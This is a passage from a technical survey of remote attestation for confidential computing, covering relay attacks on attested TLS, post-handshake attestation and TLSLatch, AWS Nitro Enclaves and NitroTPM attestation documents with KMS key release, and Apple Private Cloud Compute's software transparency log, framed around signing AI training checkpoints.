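| Privasys | Evidence not tied to the TLS session | Published seven advisories and moved to attestation after the handshake in September |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts that the formal analysis showed that its own product and the others were vulnerable. Privasys made the most complete change, archiving its old method one day after publishing the first advisories.

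Meta's case shows the limits of both an audit and a formal model. Trail of Bits reviewed the system at length without finding the relay attack, and one of its auditors told Sardar that the review had not used formal methods. In the October 2026 version of Meta's specification, the server hashes the public key and the client's nonce into the report data, which the researchers still consider vulnerable. But the server creates a new key for each request, so an attacker would have to extract sk while the client waits for the handshake to finish. ProVerif's symbolic model does not measure time, so it cannot distinguish this theft from one that takes a week. The time limit matters considerably for Meta's users, unless the keys are predictable.

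In July 2026 Sardar announced that further analysis of a production system would probably lead to three more CVEs, each with an expected severity of 9.1. Cocos AI published two advisories with that score on 16 August. One concerns evidence tied to the wrong session on Intel TDX. The other concerns AMD hardware, where the client could accept evidence whose report data was empty or missing, which made the comparison with the public key ineffective. On 24 August Edgeless Systems published a third critical advisory, with a severity between 9.0 and 10.0. Its title refers to policies that fail to detect some substituted software images, which is a different problem from a relay. The vendors published these advisories before the flaws had CVE numbers, which Sardar and colleagues still listed as expected in mid-September.

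### Attestation after the handshake

The proposed repair is to finish an ordinary TLS handshake, with an ordinary server certificate, and to attest afterwards. At that point both sides can compute exported keying material (EKM), a value that TLS derives from the secrets of the connection for use by other protocols. Two separate connections have different EKM. The proposal uses an existing standard, RFC 9261, for sending further certificates over an open connection:

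1. The client and server complete the handshake, and the server authenticates with its long-term key.
2. The client sends a request containing a value that is unique within the connection.
3. The server's TEE produces evidence based on this value and the EKM.
4. The server returns its certificate with the evidence attached, a signature made with the long-term key, and a checksum keyed with exported material.
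5. The client verifies the signature and checksum, computes the EKM for itself, and checks the evidence against it.

An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine server. The server's evidence contains the EKM of the second connection, so it fails the client's check. This protection depends on the measured software calculating the EKM itself and not accepting a value from the machine's operator. The ordinary certificate also protects against diversion, because a stolen attestation key does not let the attacker sign for the server's domain name.

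Evidence produced during the handshake cannot achieve the same result. The key for application data depends on the complete record of the server's handshake messages, which in these designs includes the evidence, so the TEE would have to include in the evidence a value that it can compute only once the evidence exists. Sardar and his co-authors proposed a repair within the handshake that changes the server's signature message, but it achieves only G2.

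As of July 2026, no one had published a proof that attestation after the handshake is secure. Sardar wrote then that he knew of no attack on it and that work on a proof was continuing. By September he and his colleagues were telling developers to switch to it urgently. That advice is reasonable, since there are known attacks on attestation during the handshake. But Sardar recommended it in 2024, citing its formal verification and lower latency, and he is a co-author of the draft that specifies the new approach.

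The charter of the IETF's SEAT working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for an attested TLS standard that keeps ordinary server authentication, provides fresh evidence for each connection, and leaves the existing TLS messages and key derivation unchanged. The last condition appears to rule out the repair within the handshake. The charter also requires the group to work with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the standard.

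The group has not yet chosen between the two approaches. The successor to the withdrawn TLS-a draft still attests during the handshake, but it uses a different binding and can optionally attest again later. Sardar and colleagues say the successor remains open to relay attacks because its binding contains no shared secret. At the March 2026 meeting, according to IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, 7 participants had read the successor's latest version and 19 had not. Six thought a separate document on use cases was ready for adoption, nobody disagreed, and 13 had no opinion. In July, IETF's *SEAT Architecture* proposed a common set of rules for binding evidence to a connection, regardless of when a protocol attests.

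Attesting after the handshake also creates a new risk, because an application can use the TLS connection as soon as the handshake ends. If it sends data immediately, it may send it to a peer whose evidence then fails verification. According to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before the attestation result arrives.

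### TLSLatch and two routes to the data

TLSLatch, a system from September 2026, addresses this risk by holding back the client's traffic. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, begin with a general analysis of what an attacker needs. They consider an attacker who reads the client's request at a substitute endpoint and passes it to the real service, so that the client still gets the right answer. There are three relevant resources:

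- T, the ability to pass the client's check of the service's identity, usually by means of a private key;
- R, access to a live TEE that the client's policy accepts;
- B, a copy of the private key or other secret that the evidence endorses.

Two combinations are sufficient:

T and R ⟹ the attack succeeds

T and B ⟹ the attack succeeds, even on an ordinary computer

The first route works only if the attacker can also read what the accepted TEE receives, so renting a machine and running the approved program on it is not enough if the program keeps its data secret. The leaked key behind CVE-2026-33697 falls under the second route.

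In some designs T already includes B. If a certificate authority signs an RA-TLS certificate, as Knauth and colleagues suggested, the same private key proves the server's identity and matches the evidence, so a thief needs only that key. With self-signed RA-TLS, T is no obstacle because anyone can create such a certificate, and the thief again needs only the endorsed key. Gu and colleagues recommend two independent keys, so that a thief who steals one does not also get the other.

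TLSLatch ties the evidence to the server's half of the key exchange, Y = g^y, which is new for each connection:

b = H(server role, group, Y)

The group is the mathematical setting the two sides have agreed on for the exchange, and b goes into the evidence. A program in the confidential VM watches the network traffic and attests Y only if an active local connection sent it. It never accepts a value of Y from a caller. Another program on the client's computer lets the first handshake message through and holds the rest until the evidence passes. It then stops intervening, and the traffic continues as normal TLS. Applications, TLS libraries and certificates need no changes.

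The paper includes a written proof for an attacker who has stolen only the service's signing key. If the request is a random ℓ-bit secret, the attacker's chance of learning it is at most 2^(−ℓ) plus a negligible amount. The proof assumes that the approved software generates y inside the TEE and keeps it there. It does not cover resumed connections, an accepted TEE that the attacker can read, or the theft of y.

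Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding without a shared secret cannot prevent relays, and Y is public. Gu and colleagues answer, in effect, that an attacker who forwards Y gains nothing because only the TEE knows y. If only the TEE does know y, the client's data is protected, though this requires more trust in the operating system kernel and the observing program.

TLSLatch was tested on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor, which has its own form of confidential VM, and with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. A 1 KB request took 6.09 milliseconds on Linux, 13.04 on Windows and 10.53 on macOS, between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds longer than plain TLS. These requests took 56.9 to 65.5 percent less time than with nested TNG, an open-source gateway that wraps the application's TLS connection in a second, attested one. On Linux, TLSLatch matched the speed of the method of Weinhold and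 colleagues, which also binds evidence to the current session but requires a modified TLS library. For 64 MB transfers, TLSLatch took at most 4.6 percent longer than plain TLS and 43.8 to 82.4 percent less time than Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service, which encrypts the data a second time. Alibaba's service was faster for 1 KB requests because it reused a key it had already established.

Most of the overhead comes from producing the evidence, which takes about 3.4 milliseconds per connection. With 64 simultaneous connections, the server handled 271 requests per second, around 9 percent of the rate for plain TLS. A batch mode that attests many connections together reached 94 percent of the plain TLS rate, but confirmation came more than four seconds after the oldest connection in each batch, by which time the client may have sent its data to the wrong machine.

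### How much the attacker needs first

Vendors have replied that these attacks do not break the TEEs themselves. Van Lare (2026) makes this argument in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, written for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. He accepts the finding but describes it as a fault in one way of combining attestation with TLS, not in the hardware or attestation itself. This is right for the CVE, and according to the NVD entry, the attacker must first extract the ephemeral key. Van Lare also says that the research assumes sound hardware, but *Identity Crisis* explicitly considers a stolen attestation key.

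He recommends attesting each enclave first, releasing a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. He argues that an impostor then has nothing to authenticate with. But the channel that delivers the secret to the enclave also needs a sound binding, and if the secret leaks, a thief can use it just like a leaked TLS key.

Requiring a stolen key limits attackers less in confidential computing than elsewhere, because TEEs are meant to guard against the people who run the machines, and those people are best placed to try the extraction methods that NVD lists. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026) propose protecting the key with SVSM, a small, more privileged layer inside an AMD confidential VM. This would help against a compromised operating system in the VM, but not against someone who can read the processor's secrets.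 Binding evidence to the session makes a stolen signing key insufficient by itself, but an attacker who has both the server's ordinary key and an accepted attestation key can still forge everything the client checks.

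## The AWS Nitro Enclaves attestation document and its public-key field

In AWS Nitro Enclaves, a feature of Amazon's cloud service, AWS's own software measures the environment and signs the result, so the evidence does not depend on a processor manufacturer. This signed evidence, called an attestation document, has a separate field for a complete public key, whereas an RA-TLS enclave has to hash its key into a short field with no fixed meaning. AWS designed the public-key field mainly so that others could send secrets to the enclave. A program that signs checkpoints can also use it, but its developer has to work around several design choices that suit receiving secrets better than signing.

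### A virtual machine inside a rented one

AWS rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* explains that a customer can use some of an instance's processors and memory to create an enclave, a second virtual machine that the original instance, its parent, cannot look into. The enclave has no persistent storage and no network connection, and nobody can log in to it. It communicates only through a local socket to the parent, so the parent can read or alter any traffic the enclave has not protected cryptographically. A parent can have up to four enclaves, and they stop when it stops.

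The Nitro hypervisor isolates the enclave from its parent instance, on Intel and AMD processors as well as AWS's own. The customer has to trust this hypervisor completely, whereas AMD's SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious one. The hypervisor measures the enclave, supplies the time, and signs the attestation document, which only software inside the enclave can request. According to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), enclaves can rely on this clock, so they avoid the problem that SGX enclaves have with dates. Nitro has no equivalent of SGX's sealing, so an enclave loses its keys at shutdown unless the application stores an encrypted copy elsewhere.

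### The document field by field

AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* specifies the document in CBOR, a compact binary format similar in structure to JSON.

| Field | Contents | Format or size |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | Identifier of the enclave, which includes the parent's instance ID | Text |
| timestamp | When the hypervisor created the document | Milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| digest | Hash function behind the measurements | Always SHA-384 |
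| pcrs | The measurements | Up to 32 numbered entries |
| certificate | Certificate for the key that signed the document | 1 to 1,024 bytes |
| cabundle | Certificates from AWS's root down to the issuer of that certificate | A list, root first |
| public_key | Optional: a public key that the enclave supplies | Up to 1,024 bytes |
| user_data | Optional: any other data that the enclave wants signed | Up to 1,024 bytes |
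| nonce | Optional: a random number from the verifier | Up to 1,024 bytes |

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the size limits on user_data and nonce. A longer AWS description, which Rust Digger's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* reproduces, specifies the same 1,024-byte limit but tells verifiers to reject either field if it is longer than 512 bytes. Keeping each field to 512 bytes or less satisfies both rules. Common RSA and elliptic-curve public keys fit easily into public_key, but ML-DSA public keys are too large, at 1,312 bytes or more. ML-DSA is a US standard for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. An enclave could put the hash of an ML-DSA key in user_data instead.

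The measurements are in platform configuration registers (PCRs), a term borrowed from TPM security chips. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six:

| Register | What it measures |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole enclave image |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and startup files |
| PCR2 | The application |
| PCR3 | The parent's IAM role, its identity in AWS's permission system |
| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID |
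| PCR8 | The certificate of whoever signed the image |

The choice between PCR0 and PCR8 resembles the one between MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER in SGX, and an outsider checking a developer's checkpoints would want PCR0 for the same reason. In debug mode, all the enclave's PCRs are zero.

The image consists of a kernel, its command line and at least two ramdisks, which are packed file systems that the kernel loads into memory. The first ramdisk contains AWS's startup program and driver, and the rest contain the customer's application. With | for joining and Z for 48 zero bytes, Trail of Bits gives the formula

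PCR0 = SHA-384(Z | SHA-384(kernel | command line | all ramdisks))

The PCR0 formula joins its inputs without marking where each one ends, so someone could move bytes from the start of the second ramdisk to the end of the first without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits found no way to exploit this but recommends also checking PCR1, which uses only the first ramdisk, and PCR2, which covers only the others.

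Trail of Bits also built AWS's startup program and driver from the published source and compared them with AWS's prebuilt binaries. The hashes did not match, and the binaries in AWS's software package also differed from those in its public repository. Anyone who rebuilt those parts from source would have got a different PCR0, so outsiders had to trust AWS's binaries.

An application can also write to additional PCRs and lock them, which fixes their values while the enclave runs. The document includes every locked PCR. A checkpoint signer that loads a training configuration after launch could record the configuration's hash in one of these PCRs, since the first three don't cover it. A verifier would have to trust the code that wrote the hash.

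### The wrapper and its verification

AWS wraps the document in COSE_Sign1, a standard structure for CBOR data with a single signature. The structure has four parts: a protected header that names the signature algorithm, an unprotected header that AWS leaves empty, the document, and the signature. The hypervisor signs with ECDSA on the P-384 curve, which gives a 96-byte signature. Gonzalez's *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* puts the document's size at about 5 KiB before any optional fields.

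A verifier then works through these steps:

1. It decodes the wrapper, extracts the document, and checks that every required field is present and has a permitted type and size.
2. It arranges the certificates in a chain from the signing certificate up to the root, using its own copy of AWS's root certificate.
3. It checks each certificate's signature, dates and permitted uses.
4. It rebuilds the exact bytes that the hypervisor signed, which include the protected header, and checks the signature on them.
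5. It compares the PCRs with its reference values and the nonce with the one it sent, and decides whether the timestamp is recent enough.

AWS's list of verification steps ends with checking the signature. AWS leaves out the last step because it depends on what each verifier wants to accept. AWS also tells verifiers to turn off checks for revoked certificates. Intel publishes revocation lists for SGX, but a Nitro verifier has to rely on the signing certificate expiring soon.

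### What the public key is for

AWS's specification describes public_key as a key that the recipient of the document "can use to encrypt data with". The longer AWS description adds that a service may also use it "to validate signatures made by the enclave". AWS therefore anticipated signing keys, but the document cannot indicate which kind of key it contains.

Each certificate in the attestation document's chain lists its permitted uses. A verifier should reject the chain if the hypervisor's certificate is not marked for digital signatures, or if a higher certificate is not marked for signing certificates. The public_key field has no such marking, so an enclave that uses one key to decrypt data, sign checkpoints and log in to a server would produce a document that looks the same as one from an enclave that uses its key only to sign checkpoints.

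As with other TEEs, the attestation document does not prove that the enclave holds the private key that matches the public key in it. A test signature would not prove this either, because the program could forward the test to someone outside who holds the key. The verifier has to rely on the enclave code measured in PCR0.

Developers can state a key's purpose in user_data, for example with a fixed label for checkpoint signing and the hash of the training configuration. This commits the program to that purpose and lets a verifier reject signatures outside it, but the code must still enforce the limit.

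The longer AWS description suggests that user_data could also let the enclave attest to an operation it has completed. A training program could put the hash of a checkpoint's manifest there and request a new document for each checkpoint. The hypervisor's signature would then cover the checkpoint directly, and the enclave would hold no private key that could be stolen. Each document would take up around 5 KiB.

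### How KMS releases a key

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) keeps customers' keys in hardware security modules and uses them on request. Suppose a company has stored an encrypted dataset together with its data key, which is itself encrypted under a key that never leaves KMS. The enclave obtains the data key as follows:

1. It generates an RSA key pair and requests an attestation document with the public half in public_key.
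2. It sends KMS a Decrypt request, through its parent, with the encrypted data key and the document. The document goes in a parameter called Recipient.
3. KMS verifies the document and checks that it is no more than five minutes old.
4. KMS compares the measurements with the conditions in the key's policy.
5. If the policy allows the request, KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it to public_key, and returns it in a field called CiphertextForRecipient. AWS specifies that the usual plaintext field stays empty.
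6. The enclave decrypts the data key with the private half of its RSA pair.

The policy conditions use AWS condition keys, which are names for values in the request, not cryptographic keys. AWS's *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS* describes kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384, which KMS compares with PCR0, and a numbered series of condition keys for individual PCRs. KMS also writes the module ID and PCRs of each attested request to the customer's activity log. Customers can run their own key broker instead of using KMS, but they have to write the verification themselves.

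A condition restricts only the policy statement that contains it. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) gives an example in which one statement lets the enclave's role decrypt only with the right PCR0, while another gives full access to the account's root identity. The second statement also lets any other role in the account use the key without attestation if that role's own permissions include the key. Someone writing this policy may mistakenly think that only the root user and the enclave can use the key. AWS warns that the default policy, which KMS applies if the customer writes none, also gives the whole account full access.

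The exchange also fails to tie the attestation document to a particular request. AWS's longer description proposes preventing reuse by putting the request's parameters in user_data, but KMS ignores both user_data and nonce. A malicious parent can therefore, for five minutes, attach a copied document to other requests of its choice. It cannot read the replies, because KMS encrypts them to the enclave's key, but it can save them and give them to the enclave at the wrong time. Because anyone can encrypt data to a public key, a parent that controls the traffic can also make up a data key and pass it off as a reply from KMS. To prevent this, the enclave has to open its own TLS connection to KMS and check Amazon's certificate against a copy in its measured image.

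Trail of Bits advises against using RSA for public_key when there is an alternative. KMS requires RSA, since AWS's *RecipientInfo* lists a form of RSA encryption as the only valid option. A program that both uses KMS and signs checkpoints should keep two key pairs and request a separate attestation document for each.

### Signing is not on the list

According to AWS, KMS accepts attestation documents for five operations: Decrypt, DeriveSharedSecret, GenerateDataKey, GenerateDataKeyPair and GenerateRandom. All five return something secret that KMS can encrypt to the enclave. Sign and Encrypt are not on the list. An enclave can still use KMS to sign with a stored key, but only with ordinary AWS credentials, and the policy cannot make the signature depend on a PCR. A KMS signing key is therefore no substitute for an attestation-bound key, because anyone else with the same credentials could get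 an identical-looking signature.

GenerateDataKeyPair gets around this. KMS creates a new key pair and returns the public key with two encrypted copies of the private key. It encrypts one copy to the RSA key in the attestation document's public_key field, and the other under a key that stays in KMS. The enclave decrypts the first copy to start signing, and gives the second to its parent instance to store. It should also request another attestation document with the new signing key in public_key, because the document it sent to KMS contains only the RSA key. After a restart, an enclave with the same PCR0 can send the stored copy to Decrypt and recover the signing key.

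A training run could then use one signing key throughout, instead of the hundreds that RA-TLS would need at Llama 3's failure rate. The enclave would have to check that it had recovered the right key, since the parent could return a different encrypted copy.

But this arrangement weakens the evidence for outsiders. The private key comes from KMS, and whoever controls the policy there can obtain it. A developer could let an employee call Decrypt without attestation, recover the signing key and sign any file, and the enclave's own evidence would still be valid. Trail of Bits describes a partial defence in which the enclave's code checks the current policy against a hash of the approved one, and the policy forbids anyone to change it. However, AWS's support staff can restore the default policy for a customer who has lost access to a key, and Trail of Bits knows of no public log that would let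 outsiders detect this. It also thinks KMS probably decrypts incoming traffic outside the security modules, which would give AWS insiders another opportunity for abuse.

If a checkpoint's recipients don't trust its developer, a key that the enclave generates and never exports is better, even though this approach requires more keys. GenerateDataKeyPair makes more sense for a company that only wants to protect its own checkpoints from outsiders.

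### After the certificate expires

The hypervisor's signing certificate expires three hours after AWS issues it, according to Gonzalez. The root certificate lasts 30 years. AWS tells verifiers to check that the current date falls within the validity period of every certificate in the chain, so a verifier that does this will reject any document more than three hours old. Gonzalez's article also recommends checking for expiry, but its sample code turns off the date check. A programmer who copies the code and does not check the timestamp or nonce would accept a years-old document as current.

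For an archived checkpoint, the verifier has to change the date check to test whether the certificates were valid at the time in the timestamp. Most of the evidence is still usable. The verifier can follow the chain to the root and confirm that nobody has altered the document since it was signed with an AWS-certified key. It can also compare the PCRs with its reference values and read the public key the enclave supplied.

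The document's timestamp is harder to trust once the hypervisor's certificate has expired. Someone who steals the hypervisor's signing key after that can forge a document with any PCRs, any public key and a timestamp from the three hours when the certificate was valid. A live verifier would reject the forgery because the certificate has expired, but an archive verifier can't rely on that check. It needs outside evidence that the document existed before the certificate expired, such as a signature from a timestamping service.

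Expiry also has no effect on the enclave's own key. An enclave could request one document at launch and sign checkpoints with the same key for weeks, and the document would not mark the later signatures as stale. To limit this, the enclave could request a new document for the same key every three hours. Over 54 days of training, this would produce 432 documents, totaling a little over 2 MB. Each document would show that the enclave was still running and still presented the same key, though the first three PCRs would still describe the software as it was at launch.

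### NitroTPM and GPUs

An enclave receives only CPUs and memory from its parent instance, so it cannot train a large model on GPUs. Some GPU instances, including those with NVIDIA's B200, cannot be parents. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, William Yap, a product manager at AWS, said that customers with AI workloads wanted GPUs, networking and storage, and that an enclave with all of these would have looked much like an ordinary instance. AWS therefore added attestation to ordinary instances.

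AWS launched this service in September 2025 as EC2 instance attestation (AWS, 2025). It uses NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that AWS attaches to an instance, and it covers instances with GPUs and AI chips. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists the P5, P6-B200 and P6-B300 families, which have NVIDIA GPUs, and Trn2, which has AWS's own Trainium chips. NitroTPM is therefore the only one of the two that works for a program that trains on GPUs and signs the results in the same attested environment.

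The customer builds an Attestable AMI, a machine image with reference measurements. The instance later requests an attestation document and can send it to KMS for the same five operations. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* specifies the same wrapper, certificates and optional fields as for enclaves, but the measurements are in a field called nitrotpm_pcrs.

The register numbers also mean different things in the two kinds of document. In an enclave's document, PCR0 identifies the image. In a NitroTPM document, PCR0 and PCR1 are constants, because AWS controls the earliest startup code and wants to be able to update it. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* tells verifiers to rely on PCR4, which covers the startup program, and PCR12, which covers its command line. The startup program contains hashes of the software it may load, so PCR4 indirectly covers the rest of the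 image. A verifier can instead check PCR7, which identifies the certificate that must have signed the startup program. PCR7 stays the same across updates, but old and vulnerable images also keep passing until the customer changes the certificate. KMS has separate condition keys for the two kinds of document, so they are harder to confuse.

NitroTPM leaves more of the isolation to the customer. An enclave has no logins, network or disks by design, whereas an ordinary instance may have all three. Yap recommended leaving out all remote-login programs, installing only necessary software, adding a firewall, making storage read-only, and allowing control only through a few authenticated functions. The attestation document proves that a particular image started, but the verifier must check whether that image keeps its owner out. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* adds that the measurements reflect the initial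 boot state, so they show a change to the running system only if it persists through a restart.

The document has no field for evidence from the GPU. On a confidential Intel server with NVIDIA GPUs, the verifier receives a separate NVIDIA report, but with Nitro it relies on AWS's statement that the GPU is inside the instance's protected boundary. Each document also covers just one instance, so in a training run across hundreds of instances, the program that signs the checkpoints would need to check the other instances' documents before using their results.

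### One company as host and attester

The main objection to both Nitro schemes is that AWS owns the attestation key and also runs the machines, so it could sign false evidence. With SGX, a dishonest cloud provider cannot simply do this, so an attacker would normally have to compromise Intel's attestation as well as the provider's server. Trail of Bits concludes that customers must trust AWS completely. The attestation document also lacks a measurement of the hypervisor, so a verifier cannot tell which version of AWS's software signed it.

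AWS replies that it designed the Nitro system without any mechanism for its operators to access customers' instances or the data that customers send to a GPU. AWS has written this commitment into its service terms, and cites an independent review by the security company NCC Group. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the review as an architecture review, commissioned by AWS in late 2022, that focused on specific claims about Nitro's programming interfaces. AWS quotes the finding that, as a matter of design, there were "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" those claims. Among other things, NCC affirmed that AWS employees cannot log in to the machines that host customers' instances.

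The review is good evidence that AWS designed the system to keep its own staff out, but weaker evidence about attestation. It covers the design as of 2023, so it cannot show what software AWS runs today, and it came out more than two years before EC2 instance attestation. The claims quoted from it concern access to customers' data, but a checkpoint verifier needs to know whether AWS could be made to sign a false measurement, for instance by a government order or by an intruder with access to the signing keys.

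How much this matters depends on who trained the model. If an independent developer rents the machines, AWS is a third party with a reputation to protect, so its signature gives the developer's claim some independent support. If Amazon trains the model itself, it both makes the claim and signs the evidence, so a sceptical recipient learns little more than from an ordinary company signature.

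## Apple Private Cloud Compute node keys and the public software log

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed the original servers and their chips, writes the software, and certifies the attestation keys, so it has even more control over the evidence than AWS has with Nitro. Apple announced PCC in June 2024. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) gives October 2024 as the release date. Apple keeps a public log of its software releases so that outsiders can find out which software the servers run, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements match an entry in the log.

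### Requests that the server has to read

End-to-end encryption lets a company carry people's messages without being able to read them. It doesn't work for requests to an AI model, because the model needs the text to produce an answer. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the provider usually promises not to keep the data, but outsiders can't check. A software update may start logging requests without anyone outside noticing, and engineers with emergency access may copy users' data while fixing something else.

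Apple set five requirements for PCC:

- Stateless computation: the servers use the data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits enforce the privacy promises, without depending on outside components such as load balancers.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around those limits, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one user's data without a broad attack on the whole system.
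- Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the same software runs in production.

Each original PCC server, or node, has an Apple chip and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. The chip includes a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects keys. The AI model runs on the rest of the chip, and the whole node acts as the TEE, so the Secure Enclave does a different job from an SGX enclave. The node can run only code on a list that Apple has signed for that particular node, and nothing can add to the list while the node is running. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. At every restart, the Secure Enclave generates new random keys for the data disk and keeps no copy of the old ones, so anything the node wrote to the disk earlier becomes unreadable.

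Such a disk suits a service that only answers requests. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, written in the week of the announcement, pointed out that the promise to retain nothing could not hold if Apple also trained models on these nodes, because a model's weights encode some of its training data. A training node could copy PCC's ban on logins and unlisted code, but it would need durable storage for its checkpoints, which are meant to outlast the machine that made them.

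### One request, step by step

When a user asks for something that requires PCC, the device goes through these steps:

1. It obtains tokens which show that it may use the service. Apple signs them without seeing them, a technique called a blind signature, so it can't later tell which device received which token.
2. It asks for a set of nodes. The enquiry goes through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's network address, and contains only what Apple needs to choose the right model. Apple's load balancer replies with a few nodes that are likely to be free.
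3. It receives an attestation bundle for each node i, with the measurements of the node's software and a public key pk(i). The node's Secure Enclave protects the private half.
4. It checks the node's certificate and compares the measurements with the releases in the public log. It drops any node that fails.
5. It encrypts the request with a payload key K, then encrypts ("wraps") K separately to each remaining node's public key:

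   C = Enc(K, request), and W(i) = Wrap(pk(i), K)

6. It sends C and the wrapped keys through the relay.
7. One of the nodes recovers K, decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The device is both the verifier and the relying party. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that a background program on the device, privatecloudcomputed, checks the nodes' attestations with the CloudAttestation library, which also constructs them. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They reverse-engineered the compiled software on a Mac and an iPhone and found that this program sends the requests and validates the nodes' attestations.

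PCC avoids the main weakness of attested TLS because the device encrypts the request itself to the attested key. An attacker who forwards a genuine node's evidence gets only ciphertext they can't read. However, anyone who extracted a node's private key could decrypt every request encrypted to that key, including recorded ones.

Apple limits this damage by sending each request to only a few nodes, a method it calls target diffusion. For example, if a device wrapped each key to 5 nodes out of 1,000, one compromised node could read about 0.5 percent of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. Apple says outsiders can also audit the load balancer's choices statistically, in case an attacker controls both it and a node. Trail of Bits doubted this, since such an attacker could probably fake the statistics unless someone measured them at the network level.

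Target diffusion does not help with signatures. A stolen decryption key exposes only the requests sent to its node, but a thief with a stolen signing key can forge any checkpoint that recipients would accept from that node. Accepting more signers therefore gives thieves more keys to target.

### The software log

Each log entry contains the measurements of a PCC release. Mortensen's simplified entry lists who signed a program, the date and the program's hash. Apple's Security Guide for PCC has an appendix on constructing a release from a node's secure boot ticket, according to the contents list recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. Apple signs the list of permitted code separately for each node, so the appendix presumably explains how to reduce the ticket to a form that is the same for all nodes running the same software.

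The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. Suppose it contains four releases, r1 to r4, and | stands for joining. The operator hashes each release, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, is left:

h1 = H(r1), h2 = H(r2), h3 = H(r3), h4 = H(r4)

h12 = H(h1 | h2), h34 = H(h3 | h4)

R4 = H(h12 | h34)

The operator signs and publishes the root, R4. To prove that r3 is in the log, it needs to send only h4 and h12. The device computes h3 from the release it is checking, then works upwards:

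H(h12 | H(h3 | h4)) = R4?

An unlisted release would give a different root. These proofs stay small as the log grows. With a million entries, a proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. If Apple adds r5 and r6, the new root is

R6 = H(R4 | h56), where h56 = H(H(r5) | H(r6))

A researcher who saved R4 asks for h56, computes H(R4 | h56) and compares the result with R6. If Apple had changed or removed r2 in the meantime, the first four entries would no longer produce R4, and the comparison would fail. For some log sizes the proof needs a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

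A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for researchers and another for users' devices, and each would pass both tests. People can detect this only by comparing roots or entries from the two logs. Apple's research tools let anyone check the log's consistency, and Apple devices keep a report of the transparency data they received, so a suspicious user could compare that data with the log researchers see.

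Apple promises to publish the software behind each log entry within 90 days of adding the entry, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. The entry already identifies the exact software, so Apple can't publish a cleaner version in its place.

Suppose Apple wanted to run a version of PCC that secretly copied requests. Devices would refuse to use it unless Apple added it to the log. The entry would be permanent, and Apple would have to publish the software or visibly break its promise to do so. The log therefore makes it hard to run such a version without leaving evidence, but it doesn't prevent Apple from releasing one. Devices accept new entries without waiting for an outside review, so the version could handle requests for up to 90 days before researchers could examine it.

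Under the same rule, a training run shorter than 90 days could start and finish before anyone outside saw the signing program. This delay matters less for checkpoints than for private data, because a company that receives a signed model can wait until the program is published before using the model, while a phone's user can't take back a request. Unlike the logs of model signatures that some systems keep, a log of signing programs would help recipients judge the signer.

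### What a logged release can still do

One of PCC's tasks already resembles checkpoint signing. Apple Reference Image is a system for proving that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The camera's sensor signs the raw pixels, and the phone's Secure Enclave signs a commitment to that signature. The raw pixels must then be converted into a viewable picture, and if ordinary software did this, a compromised program could alter the image before it was signed. The phone therefore sends the raw file to PCC, which checks the signatures and the evidence of when the user took the photograph, converts the file to a JPEG, and obtains a final signature on the result. Similarly, an attested training program could check the signatures on its training data, train the model, and obtain a signature on the result.

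Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, ask whether this arrangement also proves that Apple doesn't learn from the photographs. They write the device's test for a program B with measurement m(B) as

accept(B) = (the evidence for m(B) is valid) and (m(B) is in the log)

Neither condition concerns what B does with its input. To illustrate this, Husain and Nguyen built a small model of the system with two image-processing programs, both in the approved log. One program only processed the photograph. The other also kept a gradient, which training uses to adjust a model's weights. For 27 test photographs, both programs passed the same checks and returned identical JPEGs. Husain and Nguyen could almost perfectly reconstruct the 64 × 64 pixel image that the second program had used from its gradient of about 48 KB.

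The result almost follows from the setup, since the researchers put both programs in the log. The gradient is about as large as the uncompressed image (64 × 64 pixels × 3 colours × 4 bytes = 49,152 bytes), so the program had in effect kept a copy. The experiment did not involve Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple trains on these photographs, but it shows that the device's check can't replace someone reading the software, even if the output is exactly right. Checking the output helps even less with checkpoints. People can convert a photograph with two programs and compare the results, but nobody knows in advance what a trained model's weights should be, so recipients might not notice that a signing program had added hidden training data.

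The software is hard to read. Apple publishes compiled programs for every production release, but source code for only some security-critical components, under a limited-use licence. Dittmar and colleagues point out that researchers can't rebuild the published programs from source, and that these programs lack the internal names that would make them easier to follow.

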